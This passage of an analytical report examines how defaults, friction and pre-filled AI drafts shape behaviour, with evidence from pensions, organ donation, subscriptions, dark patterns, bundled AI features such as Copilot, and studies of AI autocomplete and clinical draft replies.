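A registered donor becomes an actual donor only if they die in circumstances that allow donation, a hospital identifies them in time, and trained staff can recover and transplant the organs. Changing the default does not bring about any of these conditions. Spain introduced opt-out in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise only about ten years later. Researchers credit the rise to changes such as a national network of transplant coordinators.

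In most countries the family also has a say, and Steffel and colleagues report that relatives almost always make the final decision, officially or unofficially. A registration under opt-in is clear evidence of what the person wanted, but the lack of an objection under opt-out is much weaker evidence, since the person may never have considered donating.

In an invented example, 100 people die in circumstances that allow donation. Under opt-in, 15 have registered. Families agree in 90% of those cases and in 50% of the other 85, which gives 56 donors. Under opt-out, two have objected and the other 98 are presumed to consent. If the families of those 98 mostly rely on what they knew of the person and agree in 57% of cases, there are again about 56 donors. Switching to opt-out has raised recorded consent from 15% to 98% without changing the number of donors.

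The real effect on families seems to vary, as refusals increased after the switch to opt-out in Chile but not in Wales. Dallacker and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to opt-out alone would raise organ recovery by no more than 5% where doctors follow families' wishes. A stricter system might do more. In Austria, for example, doctors can recover organs without consulting relatives if the person hadn't objected.

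Some people also react to the change of default itself. When the Netherlands adopted an opt-out system for organ donation, many registered donors changed their status to non-donor. Brazil introduced an opt-out system in 1997 and repealed it a year later, partly because people feared that doctors would put collecting organs ahead of saving lives.

### When an AI default determines the outcome

In these cases, the default changed recorded status more than final outcomes because people later made active choices, a change of circumstances reset the setting, or other people also had a say. Whether an AI default will have the same limits depends on which of these apply to it.

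Some AI features do nothing until the user makes a further choice. If an email program shows a "write a reply" button by default, someone who never clicks it has delegated nothing, so counting the accounts with the feature turned on would overstate delegation. Sending replies automatically is more like a payroll deduction, because it continues without any action from the user. Users may still change the setting, so those who started with it on and those who started with it off could become more alike over time, as pension savers did.

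However, if people's settings become more alike later, that doesn't undo what has already happened. An employee who joins a pension late can make up for it by contributing more, but a user who turns off automatic sending in March can't take back the emails the assistant sent in January. When an AI system's actions are hard to reverse, a default can matter even if it affects the setting for only a few months.

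Resets can make an AI default weaker or stronger. A user might lose their settings when they change phones, move to a new employer's account or switch to another assistant. In the pension studies, changing jobs weakened the effect of the old employer's default, but it also made people subject to the new employer's default. If most assistants send emails automatically by default, each reset will return people to automatic sending, and those who want to approve every email will have to turn it off again.

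Usually nobody else has to agree before a message goes out from a personal email account. At work, an administrator might disable a feature for everyone, or a colleague might have to review an AI agent's code before the company uses it. These people can limit the effect of a default, as families do in organ donation, but only if they exercise judgement. A reviewer who faces dozens of routine changes in a day might approve them with little thought, unlike a family considering one serious decision.

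The table applies this reasoning to four settings that are on by default. The last column lists predictions based on the pension and donation evidence, not measurements of AI products.

| Setting | What must happen before the AI has an effect | How well the setting should predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Button that drafts a reply | The user clicks it, then sends the draft | Poorly, because many users may ignore it |
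| Automatic sending | Nothing further from the user | Well, until the user turns it off |
| AI agent that writes code for review | A colleague approves the change | Better if the colleague approves without reading |
| Access to all of a user's files | The AI opens a file during a task | Well for what the AI could read, less well for what it does read |

Researchers measuring how much a default changes delegation should therefore count both how many accounts have the setting on and what the AI does over several months, such as how many emails it sends without the user reading them. They should also check related behaviour, since the pension evidence on debt suggests that a default can affect choices it doesn't directly cover. For example, people whose assistant handles routine email might use the extra time to read their other messages more carefully, or they might skim them because they assume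 the assistant will catch anything important.

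## How removing or adding steps changes behaviour

The pension and organ-donation policies changed what happened when people did nothing. Adding or removing friction instead changes how much effort an action takes. A shop that cuts its checkout from five pages to one click makes every purchase easier, but the default stays the same because a customer who does nothing still buys nothing.

As in the switching-cost model, a person acts only if the benefit, v, exceeds the friction of the action, c. Lowering c from 4 to 1 adds the actions worth between 1 and 4, such as a reply that someone would send with one click but wouldn't bother to type. If people judge v correctly, each extra action leaves them better off. Problems arise when people misjudge v in a hurry, or when starting something takes one click but stopping it takes twenty minutes.

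Defaults and friction often work together. A subscription that renews automatically continues by default, and the cancellation process sets the cost of leaving.

### One-click buying

One-click buying lets customers store their payment and delivery details and order with a single click. Amazon introduced it in 1997 and held a US patent on it until 2017. Unal and Park (2021), in *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, studied an Asian retailer that launched the feature in January 2017.

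Customers had to register for it, and those who did had spent an average of $14.98 a month online in the year before, compared with $6.21 for those who did not. To make the groups more alike, Unal and Park matched 801 of the 977 registrants in their sample with customers who hadn't registered but had a similar chance of registering, estimated from their purchases, browsing, age, gender and region. They then compared how spending changed in each group.

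One-click customers' spending rose by 17.4% relative to the matched group over the 12 months after registration. The increase was 29.7% in the first three months and remained statistically significant throughout the year. Customers ordered more often and bought more items per order. Lee (2023) reports in *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study* that the published version of the study found a larger increase of 28.5% over 15 months.

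Matching can only adjust for what the retailer recorded. Someone who has decided to buy all their clothes from one shop might register for one-click buying for that reason, and their spending would have risen anyway. Unal and Park's best check on this compared customers who registered for the feature between January and May 2017 with those who registered in August or September, using months before the later group had it. The early group's spending still rose by 28.4% over three months.

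This makes it less likely that registrants were a different kind of customer. But people might register when they are about to shop more, which would also explain why the increase was largest at the start. Unal and Park calculate that a hidden factor would have to raise the odds of registering by at least 80% to overturn their result, and a plan to shop more could plausibly do that. The main comparison also followed some registrants until August 2018 but the matched customers only until December 2017, so any general growth in the retailer's sales in 2018 could have inflated the estimate. The study is reasonable evidence that removing steps increases purchases, but the true effect at this retailer may be well below 17%.

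### Staying subscribed

It is hard to tell whether people keep a subscription because they like it or because they haven't got round to cancelling. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to separate the two. When a card expires or is lost, subscribers usually have to enter the new card's details, and the subscription lapses if they do nothing. A replacement therefore briefly turns an opt-out subscription into an opt-in one.

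The researchers followed subscribers to ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. Around the time a subscriber's payment card was replaced, the share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Some of those who left may have wanted to stay but never entered their new card number.

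Einav and colleagues then estimated how much sooner people would have left without any obstacle. In one model, subscribers don't think about the subscription in most months, and this inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87%. In the other, subscribers are always attentive but find switching burdensome, and that burden raised revenue by 120%. The effect varied widely between services. In the inattention model, full attention would have cut the average subscription from 14.2 months to 3.9 at one service, but only from 23.8 months to 20.4 at another.

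The card data fit both models, but the remedies differ. A reminder helps people who have forgotten a subscription, but does little for people put off by the cancellation process. In either model, making subscribers choose every six months whether to continue would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

These estimates come from people who had already subscribed, so they miss anyone who didn't subscribe because they expected to forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, included these people by randomly varying the offers that 1.39 million readers saw at a European newspaper's paywall. Each offer was a trial of two or four weeks, either free or for €0.99. Some trials became full-price subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The steps for signing up and cancelling were otherwise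 the same, so the experiment tested the default and not the amount of friction.

Automatic renewal cut the share of readers who took any subscription during the trial period by 35%. Those who did subscribe were slow to leave, so for several months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal still spent more days subscribed than readers who were not. More than half of the subscribers that automatic renewal retained did not visit the website in the two weeks after their trial.

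Miller and colleagues estimate that a slow-to-cancel reader who wanted to leave had an 85% chance of not cancelling in any given month. At that rate, about 38% of these readers would still be paying six months later. In their model, the cancellation process itself costs only about €0.22, and most of the delay comes from inaction, such as forgetting or procrastination. Making cancellation easier might therefore help less than reminding people that they are still subscribed, at least at this newspaper.

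Over the study, 23% fewer readers ever subscribed if their first offer renewed automatically. In a 2023 draft, Miller and colleagues had put this reduction at 10%, so its size is less certain than its direction. The newspaper's total revenue remained about 2.5 cents higher per reader offered automatic renewal, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The experiment also shows that looking only at people who accept an offer can be misleading. Among readers who took the trial, those with automatic renewal were far more likely to become paying subscribers, yet the automatic-renewal offer reduced the total number of subscribers. Similarly, a software company that reports how many users of an AI feature keep it on will miss everyone who avoided the feature because they expected it to be hard to turn off.

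### Making it harder to say no

Dark patterns are interface designs that lead people to buy things they don't want or reveal information they would rather keep private. Many rely on sludge, such as extra screens for anyone who tries to decline. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, and varied what participants had to do to decline it.

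In slides published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), Strahilevitz reports that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. Counting people who abandoned the experiment as refusals lowers the last figure to 37%, which implies that roughly one in eight people in that group quit before the end. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed that their money was at stake, though nobody paid for the plan.

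Everyone had the same default, so the default alone can't explain the differences. But dark patterns often combine extra steps with slanted wording, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. People declining membership could face a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Fortune (2025) reported that members had to get through multiple pages and options to cancel. Amazon had argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and that most customers found them clear.

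Amazon settled in September 2025, agreeing to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, though this doesn't show how many would have left sooner if cancelling had been easier. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel, using the same method the customer used to sign up. Amazon said this only meant keeping its existing sign-up and cancellation process, Ho reported for the Associated Press.

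### Why delegation can be easier to start than to stop

A user might need only one click to let an email assistant answer routine messages, but taking the work back a year later could require much more effort. The user has to find the setting, which may not be where they turned the feature on. They may have to relearn the task, including which colleagues expect quick replies and what the assistant has already told those colleagues. If the assistant has built up notes and rules for sorting mail, the user must also move these to another program or do without them.

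Suppose effort and benefit are measured in the same units, and starting to use an assistant takes 1 unit of effort while stopping takes 6. Someone for whom the assistant is worth 2 will start using it. If their job changes and its value to them falls to −4, they will keep it, because stopping would take more effort than they would gain. Someone else with the same job and preferences who had never started would not start now. The two people delegate different amounts only because one of them tried the assistant when it was worth having. If stopping also took 1 unit of effort, both would end up without it.

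Cancelling a newspaper subscription takes about as much effort after a year as after a month. But a user who keeps putting off leaving an AI assistant may find it harder each month, as their own knowledge of the work goes out of date and the assistant accumulates more records. This is an extrapolation from how the work is organised, since the subscription studies did not measure lost skills or the effort of moving data.

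A forgotten email assistant may also be harder to notice than a forgotten subscription. If the assistant comes with software the user already pays for, there may be no separate charge to remind them of it, and replacing a payment card won't lead them to reconsider the assistant separately from the software.

People can protect themselves by refusing to start, as many of the newspaper's readers did. Some AI users might do the same and miss out on help they would have valued. But the readers were offered a familiar kind of contract, and the newspaper told them the terms in advance. People have more trouble predicting how much of a task they will forget after a year of not doing it, so fewer may consider that loss when they first delegate.

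A rule like the one in the Amazon settlement would let users turn off an assistant from the same place where they turned it on. They wouldn't have to search for the setting, but they would still have to relearn the work the assistant had been doing.

### When removing steps helps people

Most friction is a nuisance. Typing the same address for every order or copying text between two windows rarely improves a decision. Removing those steps saves people effort even when it doesn't change what they do. Some designers add steps to give people time to think, but few steps in ordinary software have that purpose.

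The one-click study gives this objection some support. The number of returned products rose by 1.4%, and the proportion of purchases returned rose by 0.8%. Returns should have risen sharply if easier buying had led to many purchases that customers regretted. Unal and Park see the increase as only limited evidence of impulse buying. But returning a product takes effort too, so people may keep things they regret buying.

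Studies would give better evidence if they varied how hard it is to start delegating, then made it equally easy for everyone to continue or stop. For example, a company could randomly let some users turn on automatic replies with one click and require three steps of others. A month later, it could ask everyone who had turned the feature on whether to keep it or turn it off, with one click for either answer.

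In an invented example, 60 of every 100 users start using a feature when it takes one click, and 40 start when it takes three steps. If 57 of the 60 and 38 of the 40 keep it, nearly all of the 20 extra users seem to have found it worth having, and the additional steps were mainly an obstacle. If 41 of the 60 and 38 of the 40 keep it, the easier start mostly brought in people who didn't want the feature after trying it. The choice to keep or drop it should come early, before users have lost much of their ability to do the work themselves.

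The company could also keep the starting process the same and vary how hard it is to stop. If many more people stop when it takes one click, friction had been keeping them from stopping. If few more do, they may be content, or the main obstacle may be the work of taking the task back. Giving a random group help with that work, such as a summary of open conversations and a copy of the assistant's notes, could show which explanation is more likely.

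## AI features switched on by default in common software

Software companies have added generative AI, which produces text or images on request, to word processors, email programs, browsers and social networks that people already used. Many of these people never asked for it. Defaults can determine whether they see the AI, pay for it or have it on their computers, but even if all three are true, they may still do every task themselves.

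### How AI reaches people who did not ask for it

Companies have several ways of doing this, and people who object have to respond differently to each.

| How the AI arrives | Example | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Meta's image tool on Instagram | The account holder opts out |
| Installed automatically | Microsoft 365 Copilot app on work computers | An administrator blocks it or the user uninstalls it |
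| Bundled into a price rise | Copilot in Microsoft 365 home plans | The subscriber finds the older plan or cancels |
| Placed where people can't easily avoid it | AI summaries in Google search results | The user scrolls past or uses another search engine |
| Turned back on after an update | No well-documented AI case | The user turns it off again |

By default, Meta's tool let anyone tag a public Instagram account in an AI-generated image. According to *Opt-In or Get Out*, a blog post by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance, creators posted instructions for opting out, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged people to opt out. Meta backed down within days, saying the feature had "missed the mark". It had paused the tool by the time WBUR's radio discussion *Opt in or opt out?* aired in July 2026. The default could affect account holders who had delegated nothing to AI and never used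 the tool, because it let other people use AI in ways that involved them.

When software installs automatically, the person who accepts the default by doing nothing can be someone other than the user. Microsoft (2025) notified business customers that it would install the app for Copilot, its AI assistant, on Windows computers that already had its office software, unless an administrator opted out. Microsoft paused the rollout in early 2026 and resumed it in June. Gadget Review's *Microsoft Is Force-Installing Its Copilot App on Windows 11… Again* describes the opt-out as a checkbox several menus deep in an administration website. An administrator who misses the notice therefore accepts the app for everyone at the company. Individual users can still remove it, and VPN Central's *Microsoft pauses automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app* cites Microsoft's guidance that the automatic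 installation happens only once.

Some AI features are hard to avoid because of where companies put them. Fordham University's *The problem with built in AI features* describes users who feel that they never asked for features such as Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries in search results, and that they can't avoid interacting with them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and competes with Microsoft, objects in *Old habits die hard* to a laptop key that opens Copilot and that users can't easily reassign. The key does nothing until someone presses it, whereas Google writes its summary before the reader sees the page.

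Users often fear that an update will undo their choices, but clear evidence of this happening with AI features is harder to find. Mozilla makes a similar complaint that Microsoft sets the defaults back to its own products when people buy a new Windows computer, though this is mainly about browsers and other apps. Firefox 148 has a single switch that blocks all its AI features, and Mozilla says it stays on after updates.

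Google has bundled its assistant, Gemini, with other software and switched it on by default. In January 2025, it added Gemini to the business plans of Workspace, its email and document software. It dropped the separate charge for the assistant and raised the plans' prices. That November, a user alleged in a proposed class action in California that Google had turned on Gemini in Gmail and two other services without people's consent.

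### Copilot and the Microsoft 365 price rise

The best-documented dispute concerns Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, home subscriptions that include Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft added Copilot to these plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family, starting at each subscriber's next renewal.

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to court a year later. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft announced the change in a blog post and two emails to about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. The regulator alleges that these messages gave subscribers two choices, to accept Copilot at the higher price or to cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan, with the old features at the old price and no Copilot,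 but to find it, subscribers had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

Subscribers who had no use for Copilot could save A$40 or A$50 a year by leaving the default, which took a few clicks. But those who didn't know about the Classic plan couldn't weigh the saving against the effort. If all 2.7 million had renewed for a year at the annual price, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more, so Microsoft had a strong financial incentive for them to stay on the default.

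*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a commentary by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out Microsoft's defence. Microsoft doesn't dispute that its blog post and emails left out the Classic plan. It argues that new features are "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot was an ordinary improvement to a product that subscribers expected to change. It describes Classic as a temporary offer, without future AI updates, to retain people who were about to leave. Microsoft also says the emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a support article and another blog post in January 2025 mentioned Classic.

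The law firm Maddocks doubts that these arguments will succeed. Subscribers may well expect software to change, but that doesn't explain why a message about their choices left out the cheapest way to keep what they had. The firm made this prediction in commentary published in July 2026, when the court had not yet ruled.

Microsoft has conceded part of the criticism outside court, saying "In hindsight, we could have been clearer" (Maruccia, *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*). It emailed about 3 million Australian customers to explain the cheaper plans. It offered to refund the difference to those who had renewed after November 2024 and now switched to Classic, while customers who did nothing kept Copilot and got no refund.

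The response to that email would be better evidence of what people wanted than the number who stayed at the first renewal, because customers could now see both plans and their prices. If 60% switched, for example, that would suggest that many had paid for Copilot only because they didn't know about Classic. A figure of 5% would be harder to interpret, because customers might have liked Copilot or just ignored the email. Microsoft and the ACCC do not appear to have published the figure. The ACCC's chair believes that "many" customers would have chosen Classic had they known about it, but the regulator's announcement gives no estimate.

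The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into similar concerns on 27 July 2026. Its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), states that the CMA has made no finding. From January 2025, British subscribers had Copilot at no extra cost until their renewal date. Microsoft then moved them to a more expensive plan that included Copilot unless they chose another plan or cancelled. Windows Latest's *Microsoft could lose 10% of global revenue over Copilot price hike* (2026) gives the annual price of the Personal plan as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it.

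Readers offered newspaper trials that renewed automatically could protect themselves by not starting one, but Microsoft's subscribers couldn't, so this design could catch the people who would otherwise have been most careful.

Italy's competition authority opened its own case in June (Reuters, *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over 'Microsoft 365' price hike*, 2026). The case concerns how Microsoft communicated the change, not whether it may charge more for a product with more features, according to The Next Web's *Italy opens an antitrust probe into Microsoft 365's AI price rise*. The US FTC is investigating whether Microsoft uses licensing terms and AI integrations to lock in customers, according to Kim's *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (2026).

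### Microsoft's partial retreat in Windows

Microsoft began to remove some Copilot features from Windows in 2026. In a letter on 20 March, it promised to be "more intentional" about where Copilot appears and to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points" (buttons or menu items that open the assistant), starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reports that Microsoft also withdrew that feature, saying this would let it "incorporate feedback". Microsoft said in its July progress report, *Windows quality* (2026), that it still had more to do, especially in getting its improvements to all customers.

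Microsoft's retreat was smaller than it sounds. When Notepad updated in April, the Copilot name disappeared but the AI stayed, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026). Renaming a feature does not change whether it is on by default or how many steps it takes to avoid it. In June, while it was reducing Copilot's presence in small apps such as Notepad, Microsoft resumed automatically installing the Copilot app on work computers.

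Mozilla attributes Microsoft's retreat to a backlash from users. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, adds that holiday sales figures confirmed AI features had not increased sales of new Windows PCs, and that a faulty Windows update had damaged trust in the product. These explanations are compatible, and all of them could be true even if few people turned Copilot off. A vocal minority can force a company to retreat while most users leave the setting alone, so a successful protest is weak evidence of what the majority prefers.

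### Why companies release AI features this way

Microsoft says it installs the Copilot app automatically to simplify access and ensure that users "can easily discover" its features, as quoted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Apps installation on devices with Microsoft 365 Apps*. This is reasonable, since few people search settings menus for a tool they have never heard of, and they can't judge how useful it is without trying it. When features are opt-in, some people who would value them never find them. For example, Firefox can add descriptions to images in PDF files for people who can't see them, but someone who needs the descriptions may not know that the feature exists.

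Asking users about every new feature would also take up a lot of their attention. If an office program interrupted them to decide on each of twenty AI features, many would click whichever button closed the window. The CMA says it strongly supports AI adoption and the benefits it could bring, even as it investigates how Microsoft informed its customers.

But most opt-out releases do more than is needed to help people discover a feature. A company could show the feature once, leave it off and let people turn it on with a click, without raising the price by default or giving the AI access to existing files. The discovery argument is therefore much stronger for a visible button than for a more expensive plan or a tool that uses other people's pictures.

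Critics also object that switching a tool on by default can make misuse more common. In a WIRED essay, Rogers quotes law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who argues that tools designed in particular ways have "foreseeable uses". If a company opts millions of people into a tool that can produce deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), more deepfakes are likely, even if most account holders never notice the setting. Mozilla adds that repeated forced rollouts teach people that complaining is their only remedy and make it harder for competing products to win users.

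Not all critics want every AI feature to be off by default. The digital-rights group EFF wants people to have an accessible way to disable AI access, but holds that AI built into a device should never read encrypted conversations without opt-in consent. This distinction makes sense because a user can remove an unwanted button later but can't undo the disclosure of a private message. LWN's *Mozilla gets a new CEO* quotes a post in which Mozilla's chief executive describes AI as something people should be able to "easily turn off", which is a promise of easy opt-out, not opt-in.

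Firefox also shows that a feature can be opt-in and opt-out at once. Its controls distinguish between "available", meaning the user can see and use a feature, and "enabled", meaning the user has chosen to use it. Some users complained that an update had turned AI on, while others replied that "available" was a form of opt-in. Both sides had a point, because the feature appeared by default but users still had to choose to use it.

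### Exposure, trial, regular use and delegation

Claims about how many people have adopted an AI feature can refer to four different things:

- **Exposure:** how many people have the feature on their screen, on their device or in their plan.
- **Trial:** how many have used it at least once.
- **Regular use:** how many use it every week or month.
- **Tasks handed over:** how much the AI does that the person would otherwise have done.

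A default directly changes how many people see a feature but may have much less effect on how much they use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives 1,000 people an email program with a button that drafts replies. If the button is on by default, all 1,000 see it, 200 try it and 40 use it every week, for five emails each. If it is off by default, 100 people turn it on, 80 try it and 30 use it every week, for six emails each. With the button on by default, ten times as many people see it, but the AI drafts only 200 emails a week instead of 180.

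The gap could be much larger for a feature that runs without a click. If a program summarises every incoming message, exposure is hard to distinguish from use. A company could count everyone who opens an email as a user of the summaries, including people who skip them. People have handed over the task only if they read the summary instead of the email, and clicks alone can't show that.

Most of the published figures for these cases measure exposure. The ACCC's 2.7 million counts the subscribers who received Microsoft's messages, not those who used Copilot. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Mozilla do not appear to have published opt-out rates for Copilot, Gemini in Gmail, the Instagram tool or Firefox's AI features. Even a low opt-out rate would not show how many people liked a feature, because some people leave a default on without deciding to.

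Revenue is also a poor measure of demand for AI once a company bundles it into a subscription. The Next Web reports that only a small fraction of users were paying for Copilot while Microsoft was adding it to more products. Buying AI separately shows that a customer wants it, but under bundling, someone who uses only Excel pays for Copilot too.

### Comparing bundled assistants with ones people sought out

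ChatGPT's popularity is strong evidence against defaults being the main cause of AI adoption. Most people who use it have to visit a website or install an app, although agreements between companies put it in front of some of them. If defaults were the main cause, the assistants that come with widely used software should have far more users than those people have to seek out.

The closest comparison for Copilot comes from October 2025, when Microsoft said its Copilot assistants had more than 150 million monthly users and OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Copilot's weekly users can't outnumber its monthly users, so ChatGPT had more than five times as many weekly users, even though Microsoft had placed Copilot on the Windows taskbar and on laptop keyboards.

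Microsoft also reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products, a total that can include people who used a minor feature once in a month. By this broader measure, bundled AI looks about as popular as ChatGPT, but the total is a poor measure of how much work people handed over. How successful bundled AI appears depends largely on which of these figures a company publishes.

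This comparison is strong evidence that mass adoption doesn't require a default, and that a prominent position isn't enough to overtake a product people prefer. Defaults may still have helped Copilot, which might have had only 50 million users without them. ChatGPT also had an early lead, and many people may have ignored Copilot because they already had an assistant they liked. User counts also don't reflect how much work people delegate or what kind, since a programmer who gives Copilot hours of work each day counts the same as someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week.

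To measure the effect of the default, researchers would need to compare similar people who received the same assistant in different ways. Microsoft may already have the data, because it did not automatically install the Copilot app for customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It could compare how use changed there and elsewhere after June 2026. Gadget Review reports that Microsoft also initially excluded organisations on its slowest schedule for software updates, which would allow a second comparison within the same country. Those organisations are probably more cautious about new software, so the change in use after the rollout would be more informative than the level of use.

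If the default mainly helped people discover Copilot, regular use should rise outside Europe and stay higher after the first few weeks. If installations rose sharply but regular use barely changed, the default would have done little to increase delegation to Copilot.

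## Pre-filled AI drafts in writing, coding and clinical messages

In email, medical messaging and programming, some AI assistants often draft text or code before the user asks for it. The user can still change all of the draft, but how much they change depends on how good it is, how much effort it takes to replace and whether they notice its flaws.

### How a draft acts as a default

Suppose a patient writes to her doctor about a cough that has lasted ten days, and the software drafts a reply advising her to wait another week. The draft is the default for what the reply contains, because the patient gets that advice if the doctor presses "send" without changing anything. It is not a default for whether to reply, since nothing goes out unless the doctor sends it.

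The draft appears without a request, so the doctor may read its answer before thinking of his own. Accepting it takes one click, while writing a different reply takes perhaps two minutes. As in the switching-cost model, he will replace the draft only if he thinks a better reply is worth the two minutes, and he would have to spend that time again for every draft he replaced.

A clinician who edits an AI draft starts from what it contains. He keeps its sentences unless he sees a reason to delete them, and adds a missing question only if he thinks of it. He might make the greeting warmer but keep the advice, even though he would have started by asking about fever if he had written the message from scratch.

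### When people skip checking

Let p be the chance that a draft contains a mistake, L the loss from sending the mistake, and c the effort of checking, with L and c measured in the same units. If checking reliably finds mistakes, it is worth doing when p × L is greater than c. A user who believes p × L is below c will skip the check, but may be wrong about p.

Suppose checking a draft takes 1 minute and fixing a missed mistake takes 20 minutes. If one draft in ten contains a mistake, a user who skips the check spends an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes per draft on fixes, so checking is worthwhile. A user who thinks only one draft in fifty contains a mistake expects to spend just 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes and doesn't check. Over 100 drafts, this user saves 100 minutes of checking but spends 200 minutes fixing mistakes.

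A quick read may also miss mistakes. If it catches only a third of them, it saves about 0.67 minutes per draft but takes a minute. Someone who knew the true error rate would then have reason to skip the quick read, and would need to either check more slowly or start from a blank page. The rule also covers only the time and harm that the user takes into account. If the patient bears most of the harm from a bad reply, a hurried doctor may check less than the patient would want.

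People often judge from experience how often AI drafts are right, so good early drafts can mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

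The system was simulated, so these figures don't apply directly to hospitals. But the radiologists often gave the wrong rating even with each image in front of them, so looking at the evidence isn't enough to make a check independent of the suggestion.

### Suggested opinions and styles

Suggestions can also influence people on matters of opinion, where there is no mistake to find. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words with the tab key. Without telling participants, the researchers had set the assistant to favour social media in one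 group and criticise it in the other.

Participants were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, since those who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest toward its view, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). But people who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

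Their attitudes shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant answered that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted attitudes in the other direction. Both effects were small (d = 0.22 and 0.19), and the survey came too soon to show whether they lasted. The researchers made the assistant strongly one-sided and picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so ordinary writing software may have less influence.

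Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues (2026) then tested more divisive topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with over 2,500 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not, and views shifted even among those who accepted none of the suggestions.

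The effort of replacing text does not easily explain this, because people who accepted nothing had already made that effort. They were probably not more sympathetic to the AI's position to begin with, since people who disagreed with the assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer suggestions. Reading the suggestions may have given people new arguments, but PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that autocomplete shifted views more than the same arguments in a static list, so the way the text appeared during writing seems to have mattered too.

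Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman says that participants' attitudes shifted even though the researchers warned them about the bias before and after the task. Naaman also worries that a biased model could swing a close election, but this is an extrapolation from experiments that measured opinions on issues soon after people had written about them.

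AI suggestions can shift writing in one direction even when nobody designed them to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States do writing tasks about their own culture, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants toward Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote. They also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians.

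The two results may be connected. Suppose an assistant suggests "Sylvester Stallone" to everyone who begins a sentence about their favourite celebrity. Someone who had an American film star in mind loses little by accepting, but someone who wanted to write about an Indian actor has to type over the suggestion. The default therefore creates more friction for people whose intended text the model is less likely to suggest, and some of them will settle for the suggestion.

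Most participants in these experiments were paid to write and had little stake in the result. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, notes that paid participants may be less careful than real users to accept only text that reflects what they mean. Experiments could therefore overstate how much suggestions change people's writing. This caveat applies less to the attitude shifts, because participants who accept a phrase to finish quickly don't have to agree with it in a later survey.

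### How often clinicians use drafts

Medical inboxes provide evidence from real work. In April 2023, the electronic health records company Epic announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies to patients. Many American health systems have since rolled them out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement by the American Society of Nephrology.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. The software displayed a draft beside the patient's message, with one button to start from the draft and another to start with a blank reply. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it 20% of the time. Clinicians who answered more messages tended to use drafts less, so only about 14% of all replies with an available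 draft started from it. In primary care, the rate was 11% among nurses, 15% among physicians and similar practitioners, and 44% among clinical pharmacists.

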